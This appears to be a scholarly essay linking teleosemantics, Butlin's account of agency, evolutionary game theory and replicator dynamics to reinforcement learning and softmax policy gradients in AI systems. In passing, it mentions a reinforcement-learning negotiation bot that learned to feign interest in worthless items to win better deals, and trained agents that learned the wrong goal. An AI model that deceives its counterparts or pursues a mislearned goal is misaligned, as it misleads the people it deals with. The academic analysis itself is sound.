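Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from correctly labeled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas came to produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside it, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. By Dretske's conditions, AlexNet performs an action when it labels a panda. Butlin objects that AlexNet pursues no goal. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart has a function too and isn't one.

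He finds what is missing in reinforcement learning, where an output affects the next input. His main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the algorithm moves this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

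Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update corrects the whole error. Opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where picking up a jewel earns 10 points and ends the game. The first time the system picks up the jewel, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 9. It will now open the door rather than take a coin worth 3 points that also ends the game. Learning has made opening the door more likely because of what it leads to.

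Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and treats it as the defining feature of an agent. An agent selects some of its outputs in response to inputs because of a process that includes learning. This process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it promotes a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. A model remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from that process.

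By this standard, the bot trained only to imitate in the 2017 negotiation experiment was not an agent. The reinforcement learning bot was one, because each word it chose affected what its partner said next, and training credited each word according to the final deal. On this account, we can say that this bot had the goal of scoring points, but not that it meant to create a false belief. Butlin warns that his sense of "goal" doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

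Butlin's account leads to a similar conclusion about language models. He concludes that models with only pretraining are not agents, because their guesses during pretraining don't change the text that follows. Reinforcement learning on whole answers seems to meet his conditions, since each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. But if each training episode ends with the answer, the model learns to choose early words that help with later ones and gets no practice in influencing what the user does next.

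Acting for reasons may require more than this. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, proposes that a system can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to look ahead and compare the results of different actions. The negotiation bot with the hand-written search may qualify, because its search used a learned model of how people talk.

### Properties that always occurred together

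All these theories depend on saying what selection favoured a state for. Jerry Fodor argued that a history of selection often leaves this open. Suppose that in a frog's pond, all flies and only flies are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies then has the same results as snapping at small, dark, moving things. If the function of the frog's signal could equally be to detect either, the history doesn't determine what the signal means. When the frog snaps at a pellet of lead shot rolling past, it makes a mistake only if its signal means "fly".

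Fodor later developed the objection with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that natural selection and B. F. Skinner's theory of learning by reward are versions of the same idea and should face the same objections. If they are right, those objections also apply to training by reward.

Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" answers part of the objection. He described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through layers of ever smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There was selection of green balls but selection for small size, because size got the balls through the holes and colour made no difference. Two properties can be perfectly correlated even though only one of them is a cause, and no mind has to tell them apart.

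This works less well for the frog. Snapping succeeded both because the prey was nutritious and because it was small, dark and moving, though these properties mattered at different points in the chain of causes. Neander focuses on what the visual system can respond to, and Millikan on what the tongue-snapping system needs to feed the frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a more relaxed reply from Bergman, who compares the uncertainty about the frog's signal to ordinary vagueness and sees no reason to expect it to spread to human beliefs.

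A small network shows how the problem arises in training. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. During training, both inputs are always 1 and the correct output is 1. Training lowers the squared error (1 − output)² and, because the inputs are equal, changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If the weights start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If they start at 0 and 0.6, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. The two networks received the same feedback and gave the same answers throughout training, but if x₁ is then 1 and x₂ is 0, the first outputs 0.8 and the second 0.2. The feedback determined the sum of the weights, but the difference between them came entirely from their starting values. Neander's reply would help if a network could not respond to one of the inputs, but both of these networks respond to both.

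Training has one advantage over evolution here, because engineers write the reward down. If a program earns a point for passing tests, anyone can read the tests to see which inputs they try. There was selection for returning the right values on those inputs, but only selection of programs that also worked on other inputs, since working on those earned no reward. Reading the tests shows what earned the reward, but not which feature of the task the network learned to respond to. Some trained agents have learned the wrong goal when two features coincided.

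### What language models were trained for

Training can reward a language model for being right or for saying what people usually say, and these mostly coincide. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a case where they differ. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear of it and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model asked for the capital also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to give the true answer, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable next word.

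Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in using a model's history to decide which task it has. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour that produces them, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the system. Pretraining favours probable words, so it does not penalise a probable falsehood. When people then rate the model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, the meaning of an answer affects which behaviour survives. On this view, training on those ratings can give a model the task of telling the truth.

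Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had already argued along these lines in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They point out that people can think about enriched uranium even though few have had contact with it, because testimony connects them to it. They use this example to answer the worry that such a model never encounters the things it writes about, since its training text could connect it to them in the same way. Human ratings for truthfulness then set a standard that the model's statements can fail to meet.

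*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes the last step. It claims that the inner states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects those states towards human beliefs. The Polish example supports this. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", so their feedback favours what they believe, whether or not it is true. The objection is weaker when a computer runs a model's code and checks the result, because the reward then depends on what the code does rather than on anyone's beliefs about it.

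Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, rejects extending teleosemantics to language models. He argues that the theory became credible as an account of creatures without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for adequate language. He also doubts that simple minds need content, and thinks they connect to their surroundings without it. Mann (2021) discusses a related objection, that selection can direct a simple creature at a target without giving it a representation of the target. Someone who accepts this objection for frogs has little reason to reject it for neural networks.

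Someone who argues that language models can represent the world must still show that they have desires and plans. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) rejects the argument that the models can't represent the world because they were trained only to predict words. But it calls their behaviour in games merely suggestive of the plans that a psychology of beliefs and desires requires.

Williams proposes an experiment to find out what a model's inner states track. For example, written English may link Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's internal map of countries and cities to fit either the true capitals or the patterns of word use, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they moved the city locations encoded in two models away from the true ones, the models became much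 worse at naming the country a city was in. Williams points out that the team didn't test a rival map based on word use. The team also scored the models on whether their answers were true, although both had learned only to predict text, so on his account it should have measured how probable their answers were.

### The same weights with another history

If history fixes content, two physically identical systems can differ in what their states mean. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which particles collide by chance in a swamp and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on the standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs or desires.

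The same thing could happen to a network. If an engineer copies a trained model's weights to another computer, the copy plausibly inherits the original's functions, because its weights result from the same training. Suppose instead that a random number generator happens to produce the same weights. Even for a network of only a thousand weights, each either on or off, the chance is about one in 10³⁰¹. The randomly generated network would answer every question as the trained model does, through the same internal steps, but its states would mean nothing.

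Many people find this conclusion absurd. In defence of the theories, Millikan and Neander compare content to water. People once wrongly thought that water might have had a different chemical makeup, and they argue that Swampman may likewise seem to have beliefs when he has none. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favours Shea's theory for machine learning because that theory relaxes the demand for an evolutionary past. The theory would then cover trained networks but still exclude the random duplicate, which has not learned anything either.

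Butlin accepts that Swampman is not initially an agent, and applies the same reasoning to a case that engineers can build. They train one system by reinforcement learning, record what it does in each situation, and train a second system on those records to give the same outputs. The second system may behave exactly like the first, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own learning process was never sensitive to the results of its actions.

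That verdict may be right about agency, but it doesn't affect predictions of what the two systems will do where their policies agree. If the original learned to feign interest in worthless items because this led to better deals, an exact imitator will feign interest too, so a developer who wanted to stop the tactic would have the same reason to worry about both.

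## How game theory explains evolved behaviour without deliberation

Biologists can use game theory without deciding whether an animal is an agent. In their explanations, a way of fighting or sharing is common because it does well against the alternatives and offspring inherit it.

Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio already had this form. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. Each young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average 8 young each and the females 2. Parents who produce mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren, provided sons take no more effort to raise than daughters. If offspring inherit the tendency to produce sons, males become more common, without any parent having to count them, until the two sexes are equal in number and the advantage disappears.

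The best sex to produce depends on what other parents are producing, which makes this a game theory problem, although Fisher didn't describe it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Richard Lewontin first applied game theory explicitly to evolution in 1961, and John Maynard Smith defined the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972. The idea came partly from George Price, who had made a similar argument in words in a paper that Maynard Smith reviewed for a journal. Maynard Smith turned the argument into mathematics, and they published it together in 1973.

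### From rational choice to reproduction

In ordinary game theory, players choose strategies, and the payoffs measure how much they want each outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The traditional reason for expecting players to reach one is that they understand the game, work out what the others will do, and know that the others are reasoning in the same way.

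Maynard Smith and Price applied game theory's payoff tables to animals without assuming that the animals reason. In their version, a payoff is a change in fitness, and a strategy is an inherited disposition, such as attacking whenever a rival appears. A better strategy can spread without any animal switching to it, because animals that already have it leave more offspring, which behave in the same way.

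Let E(S, T) be the payoff to an animal that plays S against one that plays T. A strategy S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy S, either

- E(S*, S*) > E(S, S*), or
- E(S*, S*) = E(S, S*) and E(S*, S) > E(S, S).

Both conditions follow from comparing average payoffs when a few mutants appear. If a small fraction ε of the population plays S and the rest play S*, then S* players average (1 − ε)E(S*, S*) + εE(S*, S), while the mutants average (1 − ε)E(S, S*) + εE(S, S). When ε is tiny, nearly all contests are against S*, so the strategy that does better against S* has the higher average, which gives the first condition. If the two strategies do equally well against S*, the rare contests against mutants determine which average is higher, which gives the second.

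### Hawks and Doves

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes by display or restrained fighting even though they have weapons that could kill. The Hawk-Dove game shows how restraint can survive without benefiting the species, whereas a common explanation at the time relied on that benefit.

Two animals compete for a prize worth V = 2, and a serious injury reduces an animal's payoff by C = 4. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its rival retreats. A Dove displays, but retreats if its rival attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time and averages 1.

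| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither Hawk nor Dove is stable. Among Hawks, a Dove does better by avoiding injury (0 against −1), and among Doves, a Hawk does better by taking every prize (2 against 1). The stable strategy, M, is to play Hawk half the time. Against M, a Hawk averages ½(−1) + ½(2) = 0.5, and a Dove averages ½(0) + ½(1) = 0.5. Every mixture of Hawk and Dove, including M itself, therefore earns 0.5 against M, so they tie on the first condition.

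The second condition breaks the tie. A mutant S that plays Hawk with probability q earns 1 − 2q² against another S, while M earns 1.5 − 2q against S. M's advantage is 2(q − ½)², which is positive unless q is one half. Mutants that attack too often do badly because they injure one another, and those that attack too rarely lose prizes to M players, whose attacks meet less resistance.

Whenever the loss from injury, C, is greater than the value of the prize, V, the stable probability of playing Hawk is V/C. If C were 20 instead of 4, animals would attack a tenth of the time. The model thus predicts less fighting among animals with more dangerous weapons, other things being equal. It also predicts that animals will do worse than they could. When C is 4, they average 0.5 at the stable mix, but they would average 1 if they all played Dove.

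The same numbers also fit a population in which half the animals always play Hawk and half always play Dove. In either population, a quarter of contests are between two attackers, half have one attacker, and a quarter have none. Many other combinations give the same figures, such as one third of animals that always attack, one third that never do, and one third that attack half the time. In all these populations, attacking and displaying have the same average payoff. Selection keeps the overall frequency of attacks at one half but doesn't determine how often each individual attacks.

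A biologist could follow the same animals through several contests to find out whether each one attacks half of the time or half of them always attack. Even then, an animal that attacks half of the time might be responding to hunger or to random activity in its nerves. Similarly, if half of the opening offers from bargaining bots in a market are aggressive, the bots might all run one policy that is aggressive half of the time, or they might run two policies, one of which is always aggressive.

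### The replicator equation

The two conditions describe whether a population resists mutants, but not how its composition changes over time. For that, biologists use the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below.

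In the Hawk-Dove game, if x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a Dove earns 1 − x. The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). With 20% Hawks, dx/dt is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, so Hawks become more common. With 80% Hawks, it is −0.096, so they become rarer. The shares also stay constant if all the animals are Hawks or all are Doves, but only because there are none of the other type to reproduce. A few mutants of the missing type would move the population towards half Hawks and half Doves.

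A rest point is a population in which each strategy's share stays constant. It is stable if the population stays close to it after a small disturbance, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018) summarise the proven results in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but neither converse holds.

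A Nash equilibrium can be unstable. Suppose strategies A and B both earn 2 against A, but against B, A earns 1 and B earns 2. If everyone plays A, nobody can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But once a few animals play B, A players earn less against them than B players do, so B spreads however small its starting share.

A population can also be asymptotically stable without its mix being an evolutionarily stable strategy. This can't happen in games with only two strategies, where the two kinds of stability coincide, but it can happen with three:

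| Payoff to | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If a third of the animals play each strategy, all three strategies earn 2/3 on average. If a few extra A players join, A at first does better than average, which takes the population further from equal shares. The shares of B and C then shift too, and the population spirals back to thirds. But if every animal instead plays each strategy a third of the time, a mutant that always plays A does as well against these mixed players as they do against each other. Against another A player, the mutant gets 0 while a mixed player averages −4/3, so the mutant's descendants gradually take over.

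A population of individuals who each mix strategies is equivalent to a population of fixed types in the Hawk-Dove game, but not in every game. Where the equivalence fails, the two populations can have the same average behaviour, but whether that behaviour lasts depends on whether individuals mix strategies or each play a fixed one.

Payoffs may also be insufficient to predict the outcome, which can depend on the population's starting mix of strategies. In a two-player game, if an evolutionarily stable strategy mixes all the available strategies, as in Hawk-Dove, every population that contains them all evolves toward that mix. This can fail with more players. Bukowski and Miękisz constructed a four-player game with two strategies and two stable mixes, in which the first strategy has a share of either 25% or 75%. A population in which that strategy starts at 40% ends up at 25%, and one in which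 it starts at 60% ends up at 75%.

### When the predictions fail

The standard results assume a very large population, random pairing, rare mutants, and offspring that inherit their parents' strategies. They also assume that someone has listed the alternatives correctly. (Whether the results apply to policy gradients depends on how closely those updates follow the replicator equation.)

When animals reproduce sexually, their offspring may not inherit their strategy. Suppose the best strategy occurs only in animals with two different versions of a gene. When two such animals mate, on average only half of their offspring have both versions, so the strategy can't take over the population, however well its players do.

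In small populations, luck can outweigh payoffs. In a standard model, one animal at a time reproduces, and its offspring replaces an animal chosen at random. If a mutant's fitness is 1% below everyone else's in a population of 10, its descendants have about a 9.6% chance of eventually taking over, almost the same as the 10% for a mutant of equal fitness. In a population of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 2.3 million. A behaviour that is common in a small group may therefore have spread through chance changes, which biologists call drift, rather than because it had an advantage.

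A strategy that is stable against rare mutants can still be displaced by a larger group of newcomers. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds of the earlier game, in which a player who helps loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Reciprocators help in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Refusers never help. Two reciprocators earn 20 each, whereas a refuser earns 3 against a reciprocator, so a population of reciprocators resists a few refusers. But a population of refusers also resists a few reciprocators, since two refusers earn 0 each and a reciprocator earns −1 against a refuser. Reciprocators spread only if they start as more than one eighteenth of the population.

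Whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable also depends on which alternatives could actually arise, and a payoff table doesn't show that. For example, reciprocity no longer counts as stable if some animals help unconditionally. Unconditional helpers do exactly as well as reciprocators when they meet reciprocators, and also when they meet other unconditional helpers. The second condition for stability requires reciprocators to do better against unconditional helpers than those helpers do against each other.

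Some games have no stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If most animals play rock, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares never changes, so a population that starts with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% keeps circling and never settles at one third each. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the cycles grow wider. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the cycles shrink and the population approaches equal shares. With the original payoffs, a biologist might observe the population when most animals play rock. If she assumed that it had reached a stable state, she would look for a reason that rock is the best strategy and find none.

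### Contests between distinct roles

Hawks and Doves meet as equals, but many contests are between animals in different roles, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder. A strategy can then give a response for each role. In 1980, Reinhard Selten proved that when the two players always have distinct roles, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable only if it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that every alternative does strictly worse against it. This condition rules out the random mixing that is stable when Hawks and Doves meet as equals.

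This is because the mix can no longer meet the second condition. Suppose that all animals play Hawk half of the time in both roles, and a mutant always plays Hawk as an owner but behaves normally as an intruder. As an owner, it earns 0.5, the same as the rest. In the symmetric game, mutants that attacked too often did badly against one another. Here a mutant owner meets only intruders, and mutants behave normally in that role. Nothing drives the mutant out, so its share can drift upwards. Once more than half of owners play Hawk, intruders do better by playing Dove, and the population moves further from the mix.

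One stable outcome is the rule "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder", which Maynard Smith called Bourgeois. An owner facing a Dove gets 2 by attacking and only 1 by displaying, while an intruder facing a Hawk gets 0 by retreating and −1 by fighting, so either animal would do worse by switching. The opposite rule, under which owners always give way to intruders, is just as stable in this game because ownership affects none of the payoffs. The explanation requires only that the animals respond to which of them arrived first, though an observer of a Bourgeois population might credit them with respect for property.

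Field evidence shows that a strategic description can match what animals do while leaving the cause of the behaviour uncertain. Nick Davies reported in 1978 that male speckled wood butterflies occupying sunlit patches always beat intruders, which fits the Bourgeois strategy. In 1998, Stutt and Willmer found a link between winning and body temperature. An owner may therefore win because basking in the sun has made it better at fighting, rather than because of a convention about ownership. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change who owns a patch without changing how warm the butterflies are.

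### Where evolution and deliberation part

Evolutionary game theory doesn't require animals to reason, but biologists often expect evolution to produce the trait that a rational animal would choose if it wanted to maximise its fitness. Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), he argued that it can give the wrong answer, using the prisoner's dilemma as his main case.

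Take the helping game again, but let each pair play only once.

| Payoff to | If the partner helps | If the partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 2 | −1 |
| Refuser | 3 | 0 |

Refusing gives a payoff 1 higher whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant choice. A deliberator who wants the highest personal payoff will refuse, so by the heuristic, helping should never evolve. This prediction is right if animals meet at random, but it can fail if helpers tend to meet helpers, for instance because young animals stay near their relatives.

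Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, measure this tendency as

r = Pr(partner helps | one helps) − Pr(partner helps | one refuses).

Here r is the probability that a helper's partner helps minus the probability that a refuser's partner helps. It is 0 when pairing is random and 1 when helpers meet only helpers and refusers only refusers. If b is the benefit to the partner and c the cost to the helper, helpers earn on average b × Pr(partner helps | one helps) − c, and refusers earn b × Pr(partner helps | one refuses). Helpers therefore earn rb − c more than refusers, so helping spreads when rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping spreads when r is above one third.

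Suppose that half of the population helps and r is 0.4. A helper then has a 70% chance of meeting a helper, and a refuser has a 30% chance. Helpers average 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and refusers average 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A refuser still does better than a helper with the same type of partner, but helpers do better on average because they meet other helpers more often. If r stays at 0.4 as helpers become more common, their advantage stays at 0.2 and they eventually replace the refusers.

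Developers could produce the same effect without intending to. Suppose they test several candidate bots on the helping game and keep whichever scores best. If each bot plays against a copy of itself, a bot that always helps gets 2 and one that always refuses gets 0, so they keep the helper. If every bot plays against the same mixed group of partners, the refuser scores 1 more than the helper. The pairing rule explains why one developer ends up with a helpful bot and another with a selfish one, without reference to what the bots want.

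Brian Skyrms's *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) connects this to a dispute about rational choice. A method associated with Leonard Savage calculates an action's expected value by giving each circumstance a probability that doesn't depend on the action. In the example, the chance of meeting a helper is 50% either way, so helping is worth 0.5 and refusing 1.5. Richard Jeffrey's method instead uses the probability of each circumstance given that one performs the action. Helping is then worth 1.1 and refusing 0.9, which are the average payoffs that determine what evolves. Savage's method corresponds to random pairing and Jeffrey's to correlated pairing.

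Philosophers disagree about whether people should deliberate in Jeffrey's way. Someone about to choose can reason that the partner's behaviour is already fixed. Helping may be evidence that the partner is helpful, but it doesn't make the partner helpful, so refusing still yields 1 more than helping. Jeffrey later added a requirement, ratifiability, that a choice should still look best to someone who has decided on it. Helping fails this test because a person who has decided to help has a 70% chance of a helpful partner and, with that chance fixed, would expect 2.1 from refusing but only 1.1 from helping.

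Sober recognised that his objection depends on this dispute, and limited it accordingly. If rational people must take the dominant option, the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the heuristic. A defender who accepts Jeffrey's original method can reject that premise and keep the heuristic. There is no corresponding dispute about evolution, because helpers leave more offspring if they receive enough help, whether or not their helping caused their partners to help.

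Sober also discussed the repeated game. Suppose two rational people know they will play exactly ten rounds, and each knows the other is rational. In the last round, neither has any future help to gain, so both refuse. Helping in the ninth round then can't influence the tenth, so they refuse there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They finish with 0 each, whereas two reciprocators would have had 20. Selection among reciprocators and refusers doesn't work this way, because it acts only on the types that exist. A mutant that reciprocated for nine rounds and refused in the tenth would earn 21 against a reciprocator, one more than reciprocators earn together, so it could spread. A further mutant might then stop helping in round nine. Each of these steps requires a new mutation, whereas a person can work through them all before playing.

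### Choosing a goal that fits

The heuristic may fail in the one-shot game because it gives the imagined animal the wrong goal. Okasha and Martens tested this by changing what the players want while keeping the rules of rational choice the same. They first supposed that each player values its own payoff plus r times its partner's, a version of Hamilton's idea of inclusive fitness. If r is 0.4, helping a helper is worth 2.8 (2 + 0.4 × 2) and refusing a helper is worth 2.6 (3 − 0.4). Helping a refuser is worth 0.2, and refusing a refuser is worth 0. Helping is now the dominant choice, and in general a player with this goal helps exactly when rb > c.

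Other goals predict the same behaviour. Okasha and Martens considered one that Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. It is a weighted average of the payoff an animal would get if its partner acted as it does (weight r) and the payoff it gets given what its partner actually does (weight 1 − r). For r = 0.4, helping again comes out 0.2 ahead in both cases. An animal with the first goal cares about its partner, whereas an animal with Grafen's goal cares only about its own payoff but gives some weight to the possibility that its partner will act as it does. Someone who knew only that helping had evolved in this game would have no reason to prefer either description.

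The two goals can lead to different behaviour if animals get a bonus when both help. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 each and r is 0.3. A rare helper meets another helper 30% of the time and gets 2.5, and otherwise gets −1, for an average of 0.05. Refusers get almost nothing, because they almost never meet a helper, so helping spreads and eventually takes over. But two players who maximised inclusive fitness could both keep refusing, because helping a partner who refuses is worth −1 + 0.3 × 3 = −0.1 on that goal. On Grafen's goal, it is worth 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 = 0.05, so both would help. Okasha and Martens show that Grafen's version also matches evolution for other sizes of bonus, including negative ones.

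The goal attributed to the imagined rational animal has to stay the same as the population changes. An exact form of Hamilton's rule holds for games with a bonus, but its cost and benefit terms vary with how common helping is. If the animal's goal could vary in the same way, some goal would fit any course of evolution, and finding it would explain nothing. Even Grafen's goal may not work where animals have several partners or inherit their behaviour in more complicated ways, or where relatedness (r) itself changes. Biologists therefore have to first work out what evolves and only then ask whether some fixed goal would have led a rational animal to do the same.

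## Where reinforcement learning follows the equations of selection

The replicator equation describes how shares change in a population. A policy is a single system, but the probability with which it takes each action is a kind of share. Some learning rules change these probabilities by the same equation, so results about evolving populations also apply to the policies they train. Policy gradient methods, which trained the negotiation bots and which developers also use on language models, match the equation less closely, especially for rare behaviour.

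### A simple rule that becomes the replicator equation

In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) applied R. R. Bush and F. Mosteller's 1950s theory of learning to games. In their version, a learner takes an action and receives a payoff *u* between 0 and 1. It then moves the probability of that action a fraction α*u* of the way towards 1, where α is the step size, and shrinks every other probability by the same fraction.

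The average effect of this rule is easy to work out. Let pᵢ be the probability of action i, qᵢ its payoff, and v the learner's average payoff. With probability pᵢ the learner takes action i, and pᵢ rises by αqᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With probability pⱼ it takes some other action j, and pᵢ falls by αqⱼpᵢ. Adding these up gives an expected change of

αpᵢ(qᵢ − v),

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. As α shrinks, the learner takes many tiny steps, chance averages out, and the probabilities follow the path that the shares of a population would follow.

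The learner doesn't need to know that it is playing a game. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* makes this point about a related model, in which each agent responds only to its own rewards and the dynamics of a game still emerge. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) lists several other reinforcement rules that lead to the same equation.

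As Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the match holds only over any fixed, finite stretch of time as the steps become small. With larger steps, the learner can permanently lose a good action by chance. Suppose the better of two actions gives a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 1%, while the other gives 0.5. If the step size α is 0.1, each use of the worse action multiplies the better one's probability by 0.95, and the chance that the learner never tries the better action is about 82%. If α is 0.001, that chance is about two in a billion. A small step size makes chance loss of a good action less likely, as a large population does for a good gene. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that under this rule a policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1.

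### The policy gradient and rare actions

A policy gradient method usually changes probabilities indirectly, by adjusting the score yᵢ that the policy gives each action. Training moves the scores in the direction that raises the average payoff v. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, making pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power yᵢ. Language models choose each word from probabilities of this kind.

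Take the simplest case, with one situation and a separate score for each action. A slight increase in yᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The average payoff therefore changes at the rate

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)qᵢ − Σ pᵢpⱼqⱼ = pᵢ(qᵢ − v),

where the sum covers the other actions. Policy gradient moves the score yᵢ by this amount. To get the change in the probability, subtract the average change in all the scores (weighted by their probabilities) from the change in yᵢ, and multiply by pᵢ. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the result with the replicator equation:

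| Method | Growth of pᵢ |
|---|---|
| Replicator | pᵢ(qᵢ − v) |
| Softmax policy gradient | pᵢ[pᵢ(qᵢ − v) − Σ pⱼ²(qⱼ − v)] |

The sum covers all actions. The policy gradient has an extra factor of pᵢ inside the brackets, so an action's rarity slows its growth a second time.

Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and the other has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.99. The average reward is 0.01. Under the replicator equation, the probability of the better action grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Under the policy gradient, it grows at a rate of 0.01 × (0.0099 + 0.0097), or about 0.0002, which is roughly fifty times slower.

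A single update shows the cause. Both learners try the better action about once in a hundred attempts. With a step size of 0.1, one success with that action raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.109 under Börgers and Sarin's rule, but only to about 0.012 under the policy gradient, which raises the action's score by 0.099 and lowers the other action's score by the same amount.

Part of the fiftyfold gap comes from the choice of step size, which engineers can increase. When the two actions are equally likely, the policy gradient is half as fast as the replicator. Doubling its step size would close that gap but still leave it 25 times slower when one action has a probability of 1%, and no single step size closes the gap at every probability.

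The difference is clearer in the time a rare action takes to become common. If the better action starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and after 54 under the policy gradient. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes 6.9 units under the replicator equation and about 506 under the policy gradient. Making the action ten times rarer therefore adds only 2.3 units under the replicator equation but multiplies the time under the policy gradient by more than nine.

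With three or more actions, the policy gradient can even make the best one less likely. For example, if three actions have payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, the average payoff is 0.31. The replicator equation raises the probability of the best action at a rate of 0.0069, whereas the policy gradient lowers it at a rate of 0.00014. The middle action also has an above-average payoff and is sixty times more common than the best one, so its score rises much faster and both other actions lose probability.

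Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Settings*, worked out which starting points have this problem. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and there is a single best reply, the policy gradient eventually finds that reply from any starting point that gives every action some probability. From the bad starting points, it first heads towards a worse action, which never happens under the replicator equation. A policy that starts with equal probabilities never has this problem, but a pretrained language model starts with very unequal ones. In the journal version, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) add that an adversary can steer a learner to a bad starting point and exploit its slow recovery.

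Evolutionary stability depends on rare alternatives spreading when they have an advantage. In these small examples, they eventually do spread under the policy gradient, but a training run may end long before that. When a policy has stopped changing, a better alternative may therefore still exist but have been too rare to grow. A selection explanation of a trained habit has to show both that the habit earned more than the average and that it was common enough at the start for training to amplify it.

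### Removing the extra factor

Hennes and colleagues proposed a one-line correction to the algorithm, which they called Neural Replicator Dynamics. It raises each score by qᵢ − v, without multiplying by pᵢ. The average of qᵢ − v, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is zero, so converting the scores to probabilities subtracts nothing, and each probability grows at the rate pᵢ(qᵢ − v). In the two-action example, this restores the rate of 0.0099.

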